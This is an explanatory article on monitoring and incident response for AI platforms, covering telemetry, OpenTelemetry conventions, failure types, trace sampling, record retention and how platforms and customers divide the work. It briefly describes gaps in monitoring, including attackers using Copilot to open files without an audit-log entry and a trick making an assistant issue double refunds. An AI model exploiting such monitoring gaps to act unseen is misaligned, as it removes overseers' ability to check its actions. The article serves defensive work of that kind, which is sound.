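# Monitoring and incident response on AI platforms: which failures telemetry can detect

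## What an AI platform is and what it records

An AI platform is a shared service between AI models and the applications that use them. It hosts the models, routes each request to one of them, filters inputs and outputs, and records what it does. A bank, a shop and a hospital can all send requests to the same platform, so otherwise unrelated products may depend on the same machines and model.

Monitoring is any type of measurement of an AI system once it is at least partly in operation, as the term is used in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Incident response is the work that begins when an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, a serious disruption of service or a serious breach of rules. Both depend on telemetry, the records a running system produces about itself.

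### Models, platforms and applications

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text, such as an answer to a question. The organisation that trains it is the model developer. The platform adds user accounts, an address where other software can send requests, the machines that run the model, limits on traffic, and content filters that look for material such as hate speech. The organisation that runs the platform is the platform operator. The application is the product that people use, such as a chat window on a shop's website. The application's developer writes the instructions that the model receives with every request, connects the model to data and other software, and offers the result to end users.

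One company may fill several of these roles. Microsoft trains its own models, runs a platform where customers build products, and sells its Copilot applications to the public. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) sorts the company's technology into the same three layers and notes that organisations increasingly work across roles. Amazon Web Services (AWS), by contrast, offers other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude, on its Bedrock platform. As Microsoft tells its customers, security duties generally fall to whoever performs the task, so a company with two roles has the duties of both.

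### One request, step by step

An online kitchenware shop, for example, offers its customers a support assistant. The shop, which is the application developer, uses a model on another company's platform and has connected the model to three tools: a returns policy search, an order lookup and a refund function. These tools are ordinary software. To use one, the model outputs a short structured text with the tool's name and input values. The shop's code then runs the tool and sends the result to the model in a new request.

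On 23 April a customer writes that she does not like the kettle that arrived on 12 March and asks for a refund. The application sends her message to the platform with the shop's instructions and the list of tools. The model first outputs a call to the policy search, which returns a passage that gives customers 60 days to return goods. It then outputs a call to the order lookup, which confirms that the kettle was delivered on 12 March, 42 days earlier, and cost £45. A third model call produces the refund request, and a fourth produces a reply telling her that the kettle is within the 60-day period and that £45 is on its way to her card. She clicks the thumbs-up button.

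Each step might produce the records below, in which the figures are illustrative. Models process text in units called tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word.

| Step | Records about the step | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Filter check on the message | Passed, 0.05 s | The customer's message |
| First model call | Model version, 910 tokens in, 24 out, 0.8 s | Instructions and message; call to the policy search |
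| Policy search | Name of the data source, 0.1 s, no error | Search words; the passage on returns |
| Second model call | Model version, 1,480 tokens in, 31 out, 0.9 s | Conversation so far; call to the order lookup |
| Order lookup | Tool name, call ID, 0.2 s, no error | Order number; delivery date and price |
| Third model call | Model version, 1,590 tokens in, 35 out, 0.9 s | Conversation so far; call to the refund tool |
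| Refund | Tool name, call ID, 0.6 s, no error | Order number and amount; confirmation of payment |
| Fourth model call | Model version, 1,680 tokens in, 70 out, 1.4 s | Conversation so far; the reply |
| Filter check on the reply | Passed, 0.05 s | The reply |
| Feedback | Thumbs-up, time of the click | A comment, if she writes one |

The customer asked one question and waited five seconds. The platform handled four model calls, totaling 5,660 input tokens and 160 output tokens. The input grows with each call because the application resends the whole conversation, with the latest tool result at the end.

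### Kinds of telemetry

Engineers sort most of these records into metrics, logs and traces. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry. Its *Signals* page defines a metric as "a measurement captured at runtime", a log as "a recording of an event", and a trace as "the path of a request through your application".

Metrics are mostly counts and timings that a platform adds up over a minute or an hour. For the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, Microsoft publishes the number of requests by status code and model version, the time until a response begins, the number of tokens, and the number of calls the content filter flagged or blocked. A metric's name can mislead. In AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics*, "Invocations" includes requests that later failed but excludes those the platform throttled, or turned away to limit traffic.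 Suppose a shop sends 1,000 requests without retrying any. The platform throttles 50, and 20 of the rest end in a server error. The dashboard shows 20 errors in 950 invocations, an error rate of 2.1 per cent, but the shop got no answer to 70 of its 1,000 requests, or 7 per cent.

A log has an entry for each event. The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* records a single model call. It lists the time, account, caller's identity, request ID, model and token counts (25 in, 150 out), and has fields for the text of the request and response. The platform fills in every field except an optional set of tags, which the caller supplies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026) announced a release that lets customers attach such tags to any model call on the platform's main endpoint, so they can separate one team's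 or project's calls from another's.

An engineer needs a trace to see that the kettle question took four model calls and three tools. A trace consists of spans, one for each step, linked by a shared identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* gives the example of loading a web page, which produces one trace with three spans, for a gateway, a service and a database. For AI applications, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a specification still in development, sets out what each span should contain. The span for a model call has separate fields for the model the program requested and the model that answered, since a request for "gpt-4" may be answered by a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". Other fields hold the token counts, the reason the model stopped and, if the call failed, the type of error.

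Tool calls are harder to record because the application's own code often runs them. OpenTelemetry therefore asks application developers to add spans for tools that automatic recording does not cover. If the shop's programmers forget to do this for the refund tool, the trace will not show the step that issued the refund.

Test results come from questions that an organisation deliberately puts to the system. The shop might keep 200 customer questions with staff-approved answers, run them every night, and store the score with the date and model version. Feedback from users and staff includes thumbs-up ratings, emailed complaints, and corrections from employees who take over a chat. It covers only what people notice and choose to report, and a customer who has just received £45 has little reason to complain.

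The table's middle column lists data about a request, such as timings, token counts and error codes, while the right-hand column lists its content, such as the customer's message, the policy passage, the order details and the reply. OpenTelemetry treats instructions, messages and outputs as sensitive and often large, and under its specification recording software should not capture them unless the developer opts in. Search words, lists of returned documents, and tool inputs and outputs are also opt-in. AWS does not log model calls until the customer enables logging. This caution is partly for legal reasons. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation cannot lawfully share without consent.

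With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the trace of the kettle question would show that a search of the returns policy took place and that the refund tool ran without error. It would not show which document the search found or how much the shop paid out.

### Three kinds of failure

A model-level failure is a fault in the model or in the way the platform serves it, and it can affect every application that uses the model. Suppose engineers change the serving software and the model begins to occasionally swap two digits in long numbers. When a customer asks about order 48213, the assistant looks up 48231 and describes someone else's order. A clinic's scheduling tool that uses the same model would occasionally make the same mistake with patient numbers.

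In a use-context failure, an output or action is wrong or harmful only because of the facts, permissions or people in one use. The kettle refund is an example. In January the shop had shortened its return period from 60 days to 30, but nobody had removed the old policy from the search index. The search found the old document, the model repeated it accurately, and the refund went out 12 days after the return period had closed. The same reply would have been correct at a shop that still allowed 60 days.

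Misuse is using a system for something that the platform's or application's rules forbid. For example, a visitor to the shop's support chat might get the assistant to write fake text messages from a bank's fraud department requesting passwords. This can happen even when the model is working normally and the shop's data is intact, because the problem is the visitor's purpose. An application developer can also misuse a platform by building a product to write such messages.

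Some cases fit more than one heading. A customer who falsely claims that her parcel never came is breaking the shop's rules, but her refund is also wrong because of a fact about one parcel. The outdated policy is also a mixed case, because a model better at checking document dates might have detected the problem. It helps to ask whether the same fault would occur in an unrelated application on the same model. The swapped digits would occur there too, but the 60-day answer is a problem only for this shop.

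### Why a wrong answer can count as a success

Web services report the outcome of a request with a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, codes in the 400s point to a problem on the sender's side (such as 429, too many requests), and codes of 500 and above mean that the server failed. These codes describe only the exchange of data between two programs, so a complete, correctly formatted reply gets a success code even if what it says is false.

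Figures for availability, the share of time or of requests for which a service works, usually rest on these codes. Microsoft calculates it for Azure OpenAI as

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{total calls} - \text{server errors}}{\text{total calls}}$$

where a server error is any response with a code of 500 or above. If the assistant makes 10,000 calls in a week and 20 of them end in server errors, availability is 9,980 / 10,000, or 99.8 per cent. Suppose that 300 of the remaining calls produced false statements about returns. Availability is still 99.8 per cent, and it would be the same if all 9,980 answers were false.

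Nothing in the kettle trace counts as an error either. The content filter checks for harmful material, and a sentence about a 60-day return period contains none. The model stopped because its reply was complete. The lookup found the right order, and the payment system accepted a valid refund to a valid card. Rao and colleagues would class these as matters for operational monitoring, which measures whether the infrastructure maintains a consistent level of service. They use functionality monitoring to assess whether the system still works as intended.

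Recording the content as well would not be enough to show whether the reply was correct. The log would then contain the customer's question, a policy passage, an order and a reply, all consistent with one another, but none of them would mention the shop's decision in January to cut the period to 30 days.

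## Why monitoring and incident response are placed on the platform

There are good reasons to put monitoring and incident response on the platform, even though its records could not show that the kettle refund was a mistake. The operator handles traffic from many applications and controls the model versions, routing and access keys they depend on. It can also build a check once and offer it to every customer.

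### Traffic from many applications

Suppose a fault in the serving software spoils 1 in every 10,000 replies. The shop's assistant sends the platform 2,000 requests a day, so the shop should expect one spoiled reply about every five days. A platform with 5,000 customers of this size handles 10 million requests a day, so it should expect about 1,000 spoiled replies a day.

Someone also has to notice the spoiled replies. If the shop's customers or staff report one in 50, the shop gets a report about every 250 days and will probably attribute it to bad luck. All the platform's customers together get 20 reports a day, but nearly all of these are at different companies, so no single company has much reason to suspect a common cause. The platform operator has reason to suspect one if the reports reach it and somebody compares them.

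Pooling also helps when a fault is hidden among ordinary errors. Say that 1 in 1,000 replies already fails some automatic check, for example because it is in the wrong format, and that the new fault adds another 1 in 10,000. The shop's average goes from 2 failures a day to 2.2. A daily count that averages 2 typically varies by about 1.4 (the square root of 2) through chance alone, so nobody at the shop could see the difference. On the platform the average goes from 10,000 to 11,000, while chance variation is only about 100. In general,

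$$z = \frac{n\,d}{\sqrt{n\,b}} = d\sqrt{\frac{n}{b}}$$

where *n* is the number of requests, *b* the usual failure rate, *d* the rate that the fault adds, and *z* the size of the rise compared with chance variation. For one day's traffic, *z* is 0.14 at the shop and 10 on the platform. If an alarm goes off when *z* reaches 3, the shop needs about 450 days of data and the platform a little over two hours.

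These figures somewhat overstate how well the platform can detect faults. Real failure rates change with the time of day and the mix of customers, so they vary more than they would by chance alone. The platform can also detect a fault only if the fault produces something a program can count. An order number with two digits swapped, for example, would pass any format check.

A bigger limitation is that pooling helps only with faults that affect many applications. The outdated returns policy might make 30 of the shop's 2,000 daily replies wrong. That is 1.5 per cent of the shop's traffic but 3 in a million of the platform's, so an operator who watched only the total would miss the problem even if every wrong answer failed a check. The operator can reveal it by counting each customer's failures separately, but has no more data for that count than the shop does.

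Whoever runs a model for others has an advantage in monitoring it, because the company that trained it may not see how it is used at all. Rao and colleagues quote the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which states that developers do not know how their model is being used unless a company that deploys it monitors use or passes on what customers report.

### Control over versions, routing and keys

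An alarm is only useful if someone can act on it. If a new version of the serving software causes a fault, the operator can roll back to the old one. If the fault affects only some machines, the operator can reroute requests to other machines. If a customer is using the platform for fraud, the operator can block that customer's access key, the secret code sent with each request to identify the account. A rollback on the platform fixes the problem for all 5,000 applications. The shop can only switch off its assistant, disable the refund tool or change to another model.

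Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on their own computer, where nobody else may be keeping records. When people can only reach a model through a provider's service, the provider has more direct means to monitor and restrict use, and may be able to respond faster, according to *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024). The paper draws on a workshop that Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, held with the software company GitHub. Its conclusion is a reasoned judgement, without measurements of response times.

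When the response to a detected fault is delayed, customers can receive many more spoiled replies. At 1,000 spoiled replies a day, the platform produces about 42 an hour. If the operator takes two hours to detect the fault and one hour to roll back, customers receive about 125. If a separate monitoring company detects the fault just as quickly but needs another day to find and convince the person who can roll back the software, they receive about 1,125. One participant in the workshops behind the NIST report asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly.

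Incident responders also need telemetry. To fix a fault, they have to know which version caused it and when it began, and to warn customers, they have to know whose requests went to the faulty machines. An organisation that separates monitoring from incident response therefore has to pass information in both directions. To address this, Microsoft's security response centre, product teams and legal staff share incident playbooks on 13 topics. The centre received more than 11,000 reports of possible problems in 2025 and opened full AI safety or security cases on more than 600 of them.

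### Checks that every customer can use

If 5,000 application developers each spent ten days building a hate speech filter, they would spend 50,000 working days in total. The platform operator could spend 1,000 days on a much better filter and still save 98 per cent of that work. Participants in the NIST workshops said that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that qualified staff are hard to hire. A small developer may therefore have no check unless the platform provides one.

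Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-2 has checks on both the platform and the applications built on it. Before offering the model to developers on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, Microsoft added classifiers that filter requests and images, with stricter rules for pictures of children. Teams that built the model into consumer products such as Bing Image Creator then added safeguards suited to those products, including instructions that steer the model towards more cautious responses. Microsoft says that lessons from the platform lead to changes in the applications and vice versa, but it does not say how often.

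Shared checks work best when customers want the same thing. Almost every customer wants replies without hate speech, for example, but only some shops want replies that give a 30-day return period. According to one workshop participant, teams calculate their metrics so differently for each use that the variation "prevents us from building easy platform capabilities for monitoring".

### Objections to relying on the platform

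Several drawbacks of this arrangement come up in NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. (The headcounts do not quite agree: the report also gives a total of over 250, while the attendances it lists add up to 216.) The centre's staff also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they had heard and read into six categories of monitoring, according to what an organisation wants to know. Two are the functionality and operational monitoring already described. The other four cover:

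- **Human factors:** whether the system is transparent to people and gives them good outputs.
- **Security:** where the system is open to attack and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether the system follows the relevant laws, standards and guidelines.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether the system's wider effects are good for people.

A platform operator can do most operational monitoring from its own records. Monitoring human factors requires knowing how people react to the outputs, and monitoring compliance requires knowing which laws apply to each use. The application developer is more likely to know both. The report surveys expert opinion and published work, and its workshop quotations come from notes, so it is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of how common each difficulty is.

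The case for monitoring on the platform is weaker when an application uses several providers, though only slightly for faults in the model service. If the shop sent half its model calls to a second platform, neither operator could follow a whole conversation. A workshop participant called for common standards across providers for this kind of reason, to allow "universal security and monitoring". But pooling would hardly suffer, since the first operator would lose only 1,000 of its 10 million daily requests. The shop could also record its own traces in a common format such as OpenTelemetry's and join the two halves itself. The problem is greater for misuse, because someone whose key one operator has blocked can open an account with another.

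Confidentiality is a more serious problem. A law firm may not want the operator's staff to read its prompts, and some customers' contracts forbid the operator from storing them. But the operator can detect outages and many other faults without reading customers' text, by counting errors, timing replies and testing the model with its own questions. It needs the text, however, to find out that someone is writing fake messages from a bank.

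Even records without text carry some risk. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) that timestamps and activity details could help an outsider identify a user. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, suggest that the right amount of monitoring may depend on the type of use. Companies can gather and share more information about industrial systems that do not directly affect people. For consumer products, Stein and Dunlop consider privacy protection essential and favour less monitoring, with field tests to study direct effects on people.

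The operator also judges its own service. When it finds a fault, it has to decide whether to tell customers, who may then leave or ask for refunds. Workshop participants mentioned a lack of incentives to report incidents, and one asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring. Srikumar and colleagues note that when one company runs several layers, it may be easier to say who is accountable, but outsiders can see less of what happens.

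Microsoft's 2026 report describes an incident in which outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the Unified Audit Log, the central record of what users and administrators do across Microsoft 365. Microsoft's own, more detailed logs had captured the activity. The company analysed more than 90 million security log entries, reported finding no evidence of harm to customers and no confirmed attacks, and repaired the audit log. Customers with only the audit log could not have done this investigation. That supports placing monitoring on the platform, but it also meant that these customers had to take Microsoft's word for the result.

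Customers can protect themselves to some extent by keeping their own records and running their own tests, and outsiders can compare what companies publish. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a Partnership on AI review of how well 13 providers of large general-purpose models document their models' effects, including whether they report incidents and policy violations. The reviewers read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Such a review can identify companies that publish little, but it cannot check logs that a company keeps to itself. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep a second set of records outside the operator's control, but monitoring should stay on the platform because no one else has the operator's logs or can roll back its software.

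The hardest objection to answer is that the operator does not know the facts of each use. The shop could supply some of them. For instance, it could write a test question about returns, with "30 days" as the correct answer, for the operator to run every night. But the shop would have to update the test whenever the rule changed, and staff who forgot to remove the old policy from the search index might well forget to update the test too.

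Sometimes even the application developer lacks the crucial fact. Microsoft gives the example of someone who asks its Copilot Health service about calf pain but doesn't mention a recent long-haul flight. The service is designed to ask follow-up questions because only the user can supply the missing information. A filter on the platform would not flag an answer that ignored the flight. The objection is right that monitoring on the platform cannot replace monitoring by application developers, so platforms and developers have to divide the work.

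### How Microsoft and Google divide the work

Microsoft's internal rules for AI, its Responsible AI Standard, now treat AI models, platform services and applications as separate layers. According to the company's 2026 report, the revised Standard covers all three in a Developer Chapter. Some "core" requirements apply to every layer. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out which of its capabilities or uses need extra assessment. "Scenario" requirements apply only in particular cases, such as the most advanced models, agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft does not assign agents to a single layer, because a model, a platform service and an application may each contribute to what an agent does.

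A new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft offers to its employees or the public. Microsoft's teams have to monitor these applications after release, through methods such as logging and user feedback, and write an incident response plan. Where feasible, they also coordinate with the original developer. Under this chapter, running an application brings its own monitoring duties, even for a company that did not build it.

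The Standard governs Microsoft's own teams. For Azure customers, Microsoft publishes a shared-responsibility page that divides the work into a slightly different set of layers: the AI platform, which includes the model; the application; and the way people use the application. Each party's duties depend on the type of service. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* describes the division roughly as follows.

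| Type of service | Microsoft's part | The customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Software as a service: a finished application, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot | Runs the application, the model and the safety systems, and governs plugins | Trains users, sets usage policies and makes sure that people review outputs |
| Platform as a service: hosted models on which customers build | Runs and secures the platform; shares responsibility for model design, tuning and integration | Chooses the model, writes prompts, connects data and tools, and builds the application's safety system |
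| Infrastructure as a service: rented machines and storage | Provides secure infrastructure | Designs and runs the models and applications, and manages infrastructure where applicable |

With every type of service, customers control who has access, oversee their use of AI and manage their own data throughout its life. Buying a finished support assistant would have saved the kitchenware shop a lot of work, but the shop would still have had to remove its old returns policy.

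Google Cloud's shared-responsibility page for the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform similarly makes customers responsible for securing their own applications and monitoring them for security incidents. It calls customers "the expert" in the security and regulatory requirements of their own business. For each control in its AI security framework, Google Cloud (2025) also lists what Google builds in and what customers should consider setting up themselves. As on Azure, the division of responsibility depends on the service, and Google Cloud assigns customers a large share when they build, train and deploy their own models.

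In the earlier example, the operator could pool the 20 scattered complaints a day only if the companies that received them passed them on. Google tells customers on its page to report incidents to it "as necessary", while Microsoft's overview does not list reporting among the customer's duties. Google's wording still leaves much to customers' judgement, and a shop that gets one odd complaint in 250 days may see no need to report it.

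### The evidence and powers of each party

Rao and colleagues cite earlier work finding that developers, hosts and providers have "only partial information" about AI systems after release. *Safe beyond sale*, by Stein and Dunlop, uses the same words and explains that most companies have the information their normal business produces but lack information that requires a dedicated study. For example, a platform operator knows how many requests a recruitment company sends, but someone would have to compare the decisions of the company's application across groups of people to find out whether it treats applicants unfairly.

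Stein and Dunlop also count people affected by an AI system they don't use, such as those job applicants, among the parties with relevant information. The table below adds model developers and outside bodies. A company with several roles has the evidence and powers of each.

| Party | Evidence it holds | Action it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training records and test results; data on use if it hosts the model or the host shares them | Correct the model, withdraw a version, warn hosts |
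| Platform operator | Errors, timings, versions and filter results for all customers; text where contracts allow | Roll back, reroute, block a key, change a filter, notify customers |
| Application developer | Its instructions, documents, tool records and traces; its business rules; complaints | Correct a document, disable a tool, change model, require human approval, contact users |
| User | What they meant to ask, their circumstances and what happened afterwards | Check or correct an answer, complain, stop using the application |
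| Affected person who is not a user | The harm itself, perhaps without knowing that AI played a part | Complain, appeal against a decision, go to a regulator or court |
| Regulators and outside researchers | Published reports, their own tests, and data that companies share or the law obliges them to hand over | Compare providers and publish findings; regulators can also investigate and order changes where the law allows |

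## Choosing what to record and how long to keep it

Before anything goes wrong, the platform operator and the application developer have to decide what to record, because they can't add missing fields to old logs. One way is to list the questions an investigator is likely to ask and work out which fields would answer them.

### Questions an investigator will ask

If customers complain about swapped digits in order numbers, the operator's engineers will want to know when the fault began, which machines produce it and whose requests it affected. Someone at the shop investigating the kettle refund will want to know which document the model used and how much the shop paid. The fields below are meant to answer questions like these.

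| Question | Fields that answer it | What nobody can tell without them |
|---|---|---|
| Did an update cause the fault? | Time, exact model version, version of the serving software | Whether the errors began before or after the update |
| Did the developer change the instructions? | Prompt version | Whether the model got worse or someone edited its instructions |
| Can engineers reproduce the reply? | Settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness the model uses) and the limit on length | Whether a rerun differs because of the fault or because of other settings |
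| Do only some machines produce the fault? | Server pool, hardware type, region | Which machines to take out of service |
| Where did a false statement come from? | Identifier and version of each document the search returned | Whether the model repeated an old document or made the statement up |
| What did the application do? | Tool calls with inputs and results | Whether the shop paid a refund or the model only promised one |
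| Why did a harmful reply get through? | Filter version, score, threshold and decision | Whether the filter misjudged the reply or never ran |
| Whom should the operator warn or block? | Account, application and conversation identifiers | Which customers received faulty replies, and which requests belong together |

Recording a single field, such as which server pool (a group of machines with the same setup) handled each request, can make a fault much easier to detect. The earlier fault increased the platform's daily failures from 10,000 to 11,000, a rise of 10 times the chance variation. If all the extra failures came from one pool that handles a tenth of the traffic, that pool's daily failures would go from 1,000 to 2,000. That rise is about 32 times the pool's chance variation, and the engineers would know where to look.

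Each record has to identify the model version and the instructions that were in use at the time. If a log contains only the name "model-a", a reader can't tell that the platform moved that name to a new version on Tuesday. The shop's instructions also change, so each record needs their version number too. The shop can store the wording of each version once, rather than in every record.

Documents need version numbers too. Suppose the shop had pasted its new returns policy over the old one under the same identifier, but the search index still held the old text. The investigator would follow the log to a document that gives customers 30 days, although the model had read one that gave them 60. A fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, would reveal the mismatch.

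### What the OpenTelemetry conventions leave optional

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give many of these fields standard names and requirement levels. Only two fields are required for every model call: the type of operation and the provider. Others are required under certain conditions, such as the error type when a call fails and the conversation identifier when the software has it. The exact version of the model that answered, the temperature, the token counts and the response identifier are only "recommended", and the text of prompts and responses is opt-in.

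Here is a shortened trace of the kettle question in this format, without the field-name prefixes. Lines marked "opt-in" appear only if the shop's programmers have turned them on.

```
invoke_agent support-assistant     5.0 s
|    agent.version = 14   conversation.id = c-7719
|-- chat model-a                   0.8 s
|      response.model = model-a-0302   response.id = r-501
|-- retrieval shop-policies        0.1 s
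|      (opt-in) documents = returns-2024, score 0.91
|-- chat model-a                   0.9 s
|-- execute_tool order_lookup      0.2 s
|      (opt-in) result = delivered 12 March, £45
|-- chat model-a                   0.9 s
|-- execute_tool refund            0.6 s
|      (opt-in) arguments = order 51877, £45
|-- chat model-a                   1.4 s
       response.model = model-a-0302   response.id = r-504
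```

The timings are useful even without the opt-in lines. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question, possibly because of the model, a slow tool or a loop of retries. In the kettle trace, the seven steps add up to 4.9 seconds, and the two filter checks took the other 0.1 seconds. The conventions have no standard operation name for these checks, so the shop would have to define its own.

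OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a later list of the fields, includes the agent's version, the name of a prompt and the scores from automatic evaluations, but has no fields for the prompt's version, server pool, hardware type, region or filter decision. Developers can add custom fields, and OpenTelemetry's general conventions cover some of these, such as the region. But the shop cannot record which machine handled the request, because the platform does not normally disclose this. Only the operator can keep that field, and the response identifier (r-504 in the trace) lets the two organisations match their records. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the main challenges of monitoring, and this example is a simple case with only two organisations.

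Some fields can also be wrong. Many platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format, so recording software may put "openai" in the provider field when another company's model is answering. OpenTelemetry advises checking the model names and the server address as well.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing. Existing recording software is supposed to keep using the old version of the conventions by default, so two programs at the same company may use different names for the same thing. For instance, the field for the number of input tokens used to be called "prompt_tokens" and is now called "input_tokens". A dashboard that looks only for the new name would show no count for the older program, and no error. TrueFoundry, which sells software for routing and recording model calls, also warns that support for recording content varies between programming languages. A developer should therefore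 send a few known requests and check that every expected field arrives.

### Recording every request or a sample

A platform can reduce costs by keeping traces for a random sample of requests. This works well for common events and badly for rare ones. If the platform keeps each trace with probability *p*, the chance that an event that happens *k* times leaves no record at all is

$$P(\text{no record}) = (1-p)^k$$

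Suppose that 50 visitors find a phrase that makes the shop's assistant refund the same order twice. If the platform samples 1 per cent of conversations, there is about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that it records none of the 50. For a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one, either the trick would have to work about 300 times or the platform would have to sample 5.8 per cent of conversations. Even with one record, the shop would not know which other customers received double refunds.

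Sampling also slows detection of more common faults. If the platform counted failures only in a 1 per cent sample, it would need a hundred times as much traffic to detect the same fault, or about nine days instead of a little over two hours. A counter takes up the same space however many requests it records, so the operator should count every request and sample only the traces.

The platform should also decide whether to keep each trace as a whole. If it sampled each of the four model calls in the kettle question independently at 1 per cent, it would keep all four for only one such question in 100 million.

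Software can decide whether to keep a trace when a model call starts or after the trace is complete. For decisions at the start, OpenTelemetry lists fields that should be available, including the type of operation, the requested model and the server's address. These fields are enough to keep every call to a newly released model, but they can't identify which calls will fail. To select failed calls, the software has to hold each trace until it ends, which takes more memory and computing.

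A common rule is to keep all traces with errors and a small share of the rest. The kettle refund had no errors, so this rule would probably have discarded its trace. The shop would do better to keep every trace in which the assistant spent money or changed an order, along with every complaint and a random sample of ordinary conversations. It still needs the random sample because only that part shows what normal traffic looks like.

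### Recording content or counts

Counts measure only what someone decided to track in advance. If the operator learns in June that the model has been swapping digits since May, a count of badly formatted replies will not help, because the swapped numbers had the right format. If the operator has also kept the text of requests and replies, engineers can write a new check and run it on all the traffic from May.

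The volume is manageable for short conversations. At about four characters per token, the average model call in the kettle question contains nearly 6 kilobytes of text. A platform with 10 million such calls a day would collect about 58 gigabytes a day, or 1.7 terabytes a month. The fourth call already contains all the text of the first three, so the platform could store only that call's input and output. This would take 1,750 tokens instead of 5,820, or 70 per cent less. Agents that work through long documents produce far more text, and making any of it searchable adds to the cost.

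OpenTelemetry describes two options for developers who decide to record content. They can put the text in the trace itself, which suits testing before release, or systems that have modest volumes and storage that meets privacy rules. For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference in the trace. The shop could then let its programmers see timings and errors but allow only two trained staff members to open conversations.

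The conventions also allow for a hook, a small program that processes the text before it is stored. The shop could use it to remove card numbers and home addresses. The hook should run whether or not the sampling rule keeps the trace, so the shop can have a conversation's text but no trace that refers to it. For the shop to find such a conversation again, the hook has to save the trace's identifier with the text.

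### How long to keep records

Records are useful only if they last until someone discovers the problem. If a fault began *D* days before its discovery and the platform keeps records for *R* days, the records cover this share of the fault's history:

$$\text{share covered} = \min\left(1, \frac{R}{D}\right)$$

An operator that keeps records for 30 days can review the full history of a fault if it discovers the fault within 20 days. If it waits for a report from one small shop, which took about 250 days in the earlier example, only 12 per cent of that history is left. Records also keep expiring during an investigation, so investigators should stop the automatic deletion of relevant records as soon as they open a case.

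The shop can keep different records for different lengths of time. It might keep monthly counts for several years, trace fields without text for a year, and conversations for 60 days. It would keep the inputs and results of the refund tool for as long as it needs them for its accounts. If staff discovered the outdated policy in late June, most of the conversations since January would be gone, but they could still compare each refund with its delivery date and list the ones that came too late.

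OpenAI stores two kinds of data from its API customers: abuse monitoring logs and application state. The logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as the results of automatic classifiers. OpenAI creates these logs for all API features by default and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI has a reasonable need. Application state is data that some features must store to work.

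Some customers do not want the operator to keep their text even for 30 days. Under zero data retention, the operator agrees not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. OpenAI offers this on its API to "qualifying organizations", according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Customers need OpenAI's approval, according to Arkolith's summary of the policy, *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*.

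OpenAI still retains some data under a zero data retention agreement. It can make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, and features that depend on stored files or conversations still store them. OpenAI also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them.

Retention periods alone are a poor basis for comparing platforms, because they may apply to different logs. Amazon Bedrock's log of model calls, described earlier, is for the customer, who has to turn it on, while OpenAI's abuse monitoring log is for OpenAI's use and is on by default. A customer comparing platforms should find out whether the operator itself stores prompts and outputs, for how long, which models and features are exceptions, what happens to flagged requests, and who can read them.

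### Checks that work without stored content

Even under zero data retention, the platform has to process the text to answer, and it can run checks at the same time. Deleting the text afterwards mainly affects checks that review past text.

| Check | Can the operator do it without storing text? |
|---|---|
| Filtering each request and reply | Yes, before the platform deletes the text |
| Counting errors, tokens and delays | Yes |
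| Running its own test questions | Yes, because the text is the operator's own |
| Reviewing a reply after a complaint | Only if the customer supplies the text |
| Running a new filter over last month's traffic | No |
| Linking requests that look harmless one by one | Partly, from account identifiers, times and filter results |

A filter can still block a fake bank message under zero data retention, but investigating afterwards is harder. Suppose the filter flags 40 requests from one account in an hour. The account might belong to a criminal, or to a bank that is training its staff to recognise fraud. A reviewer who has only the number 40 cannot tell which. The platform also cannot measure how many fake messages the filter let through, because there are no old replies to check.

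OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing to reduce this problem. According to Arkolith, the system searches for patterns across related interactions and returns limited safety signals to OpenAI. The text stays on machines the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. Searching across interactions could help with agents, whose individual steps may look harmless even when the whole sequence is harmful. But the description covers only the design and gives no detection rates. A reviewer who receives a limited signal also has less information than one who can read the conversation.

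The customer can also keep the text. If the operator kept no text under zero data retention, the shop could still store its own conversations and send the operator one faulty reply with its response identifier. That would work for the swapped digits, because the shop wants the fault fixed, but not for misuse by the customer, who has reason to delete the evidence.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

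Even a record that an organisation has chosen to keep may be incomplete, as in the Copilot incident in Microsoft's 2026 report. Microsoft names no researcher, but the incident appears to be one that a researcher came across in July 2025 and described in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. heise online's news report *AI assistant* identifies him as Zack Korman, chief technical officer of a technology company.

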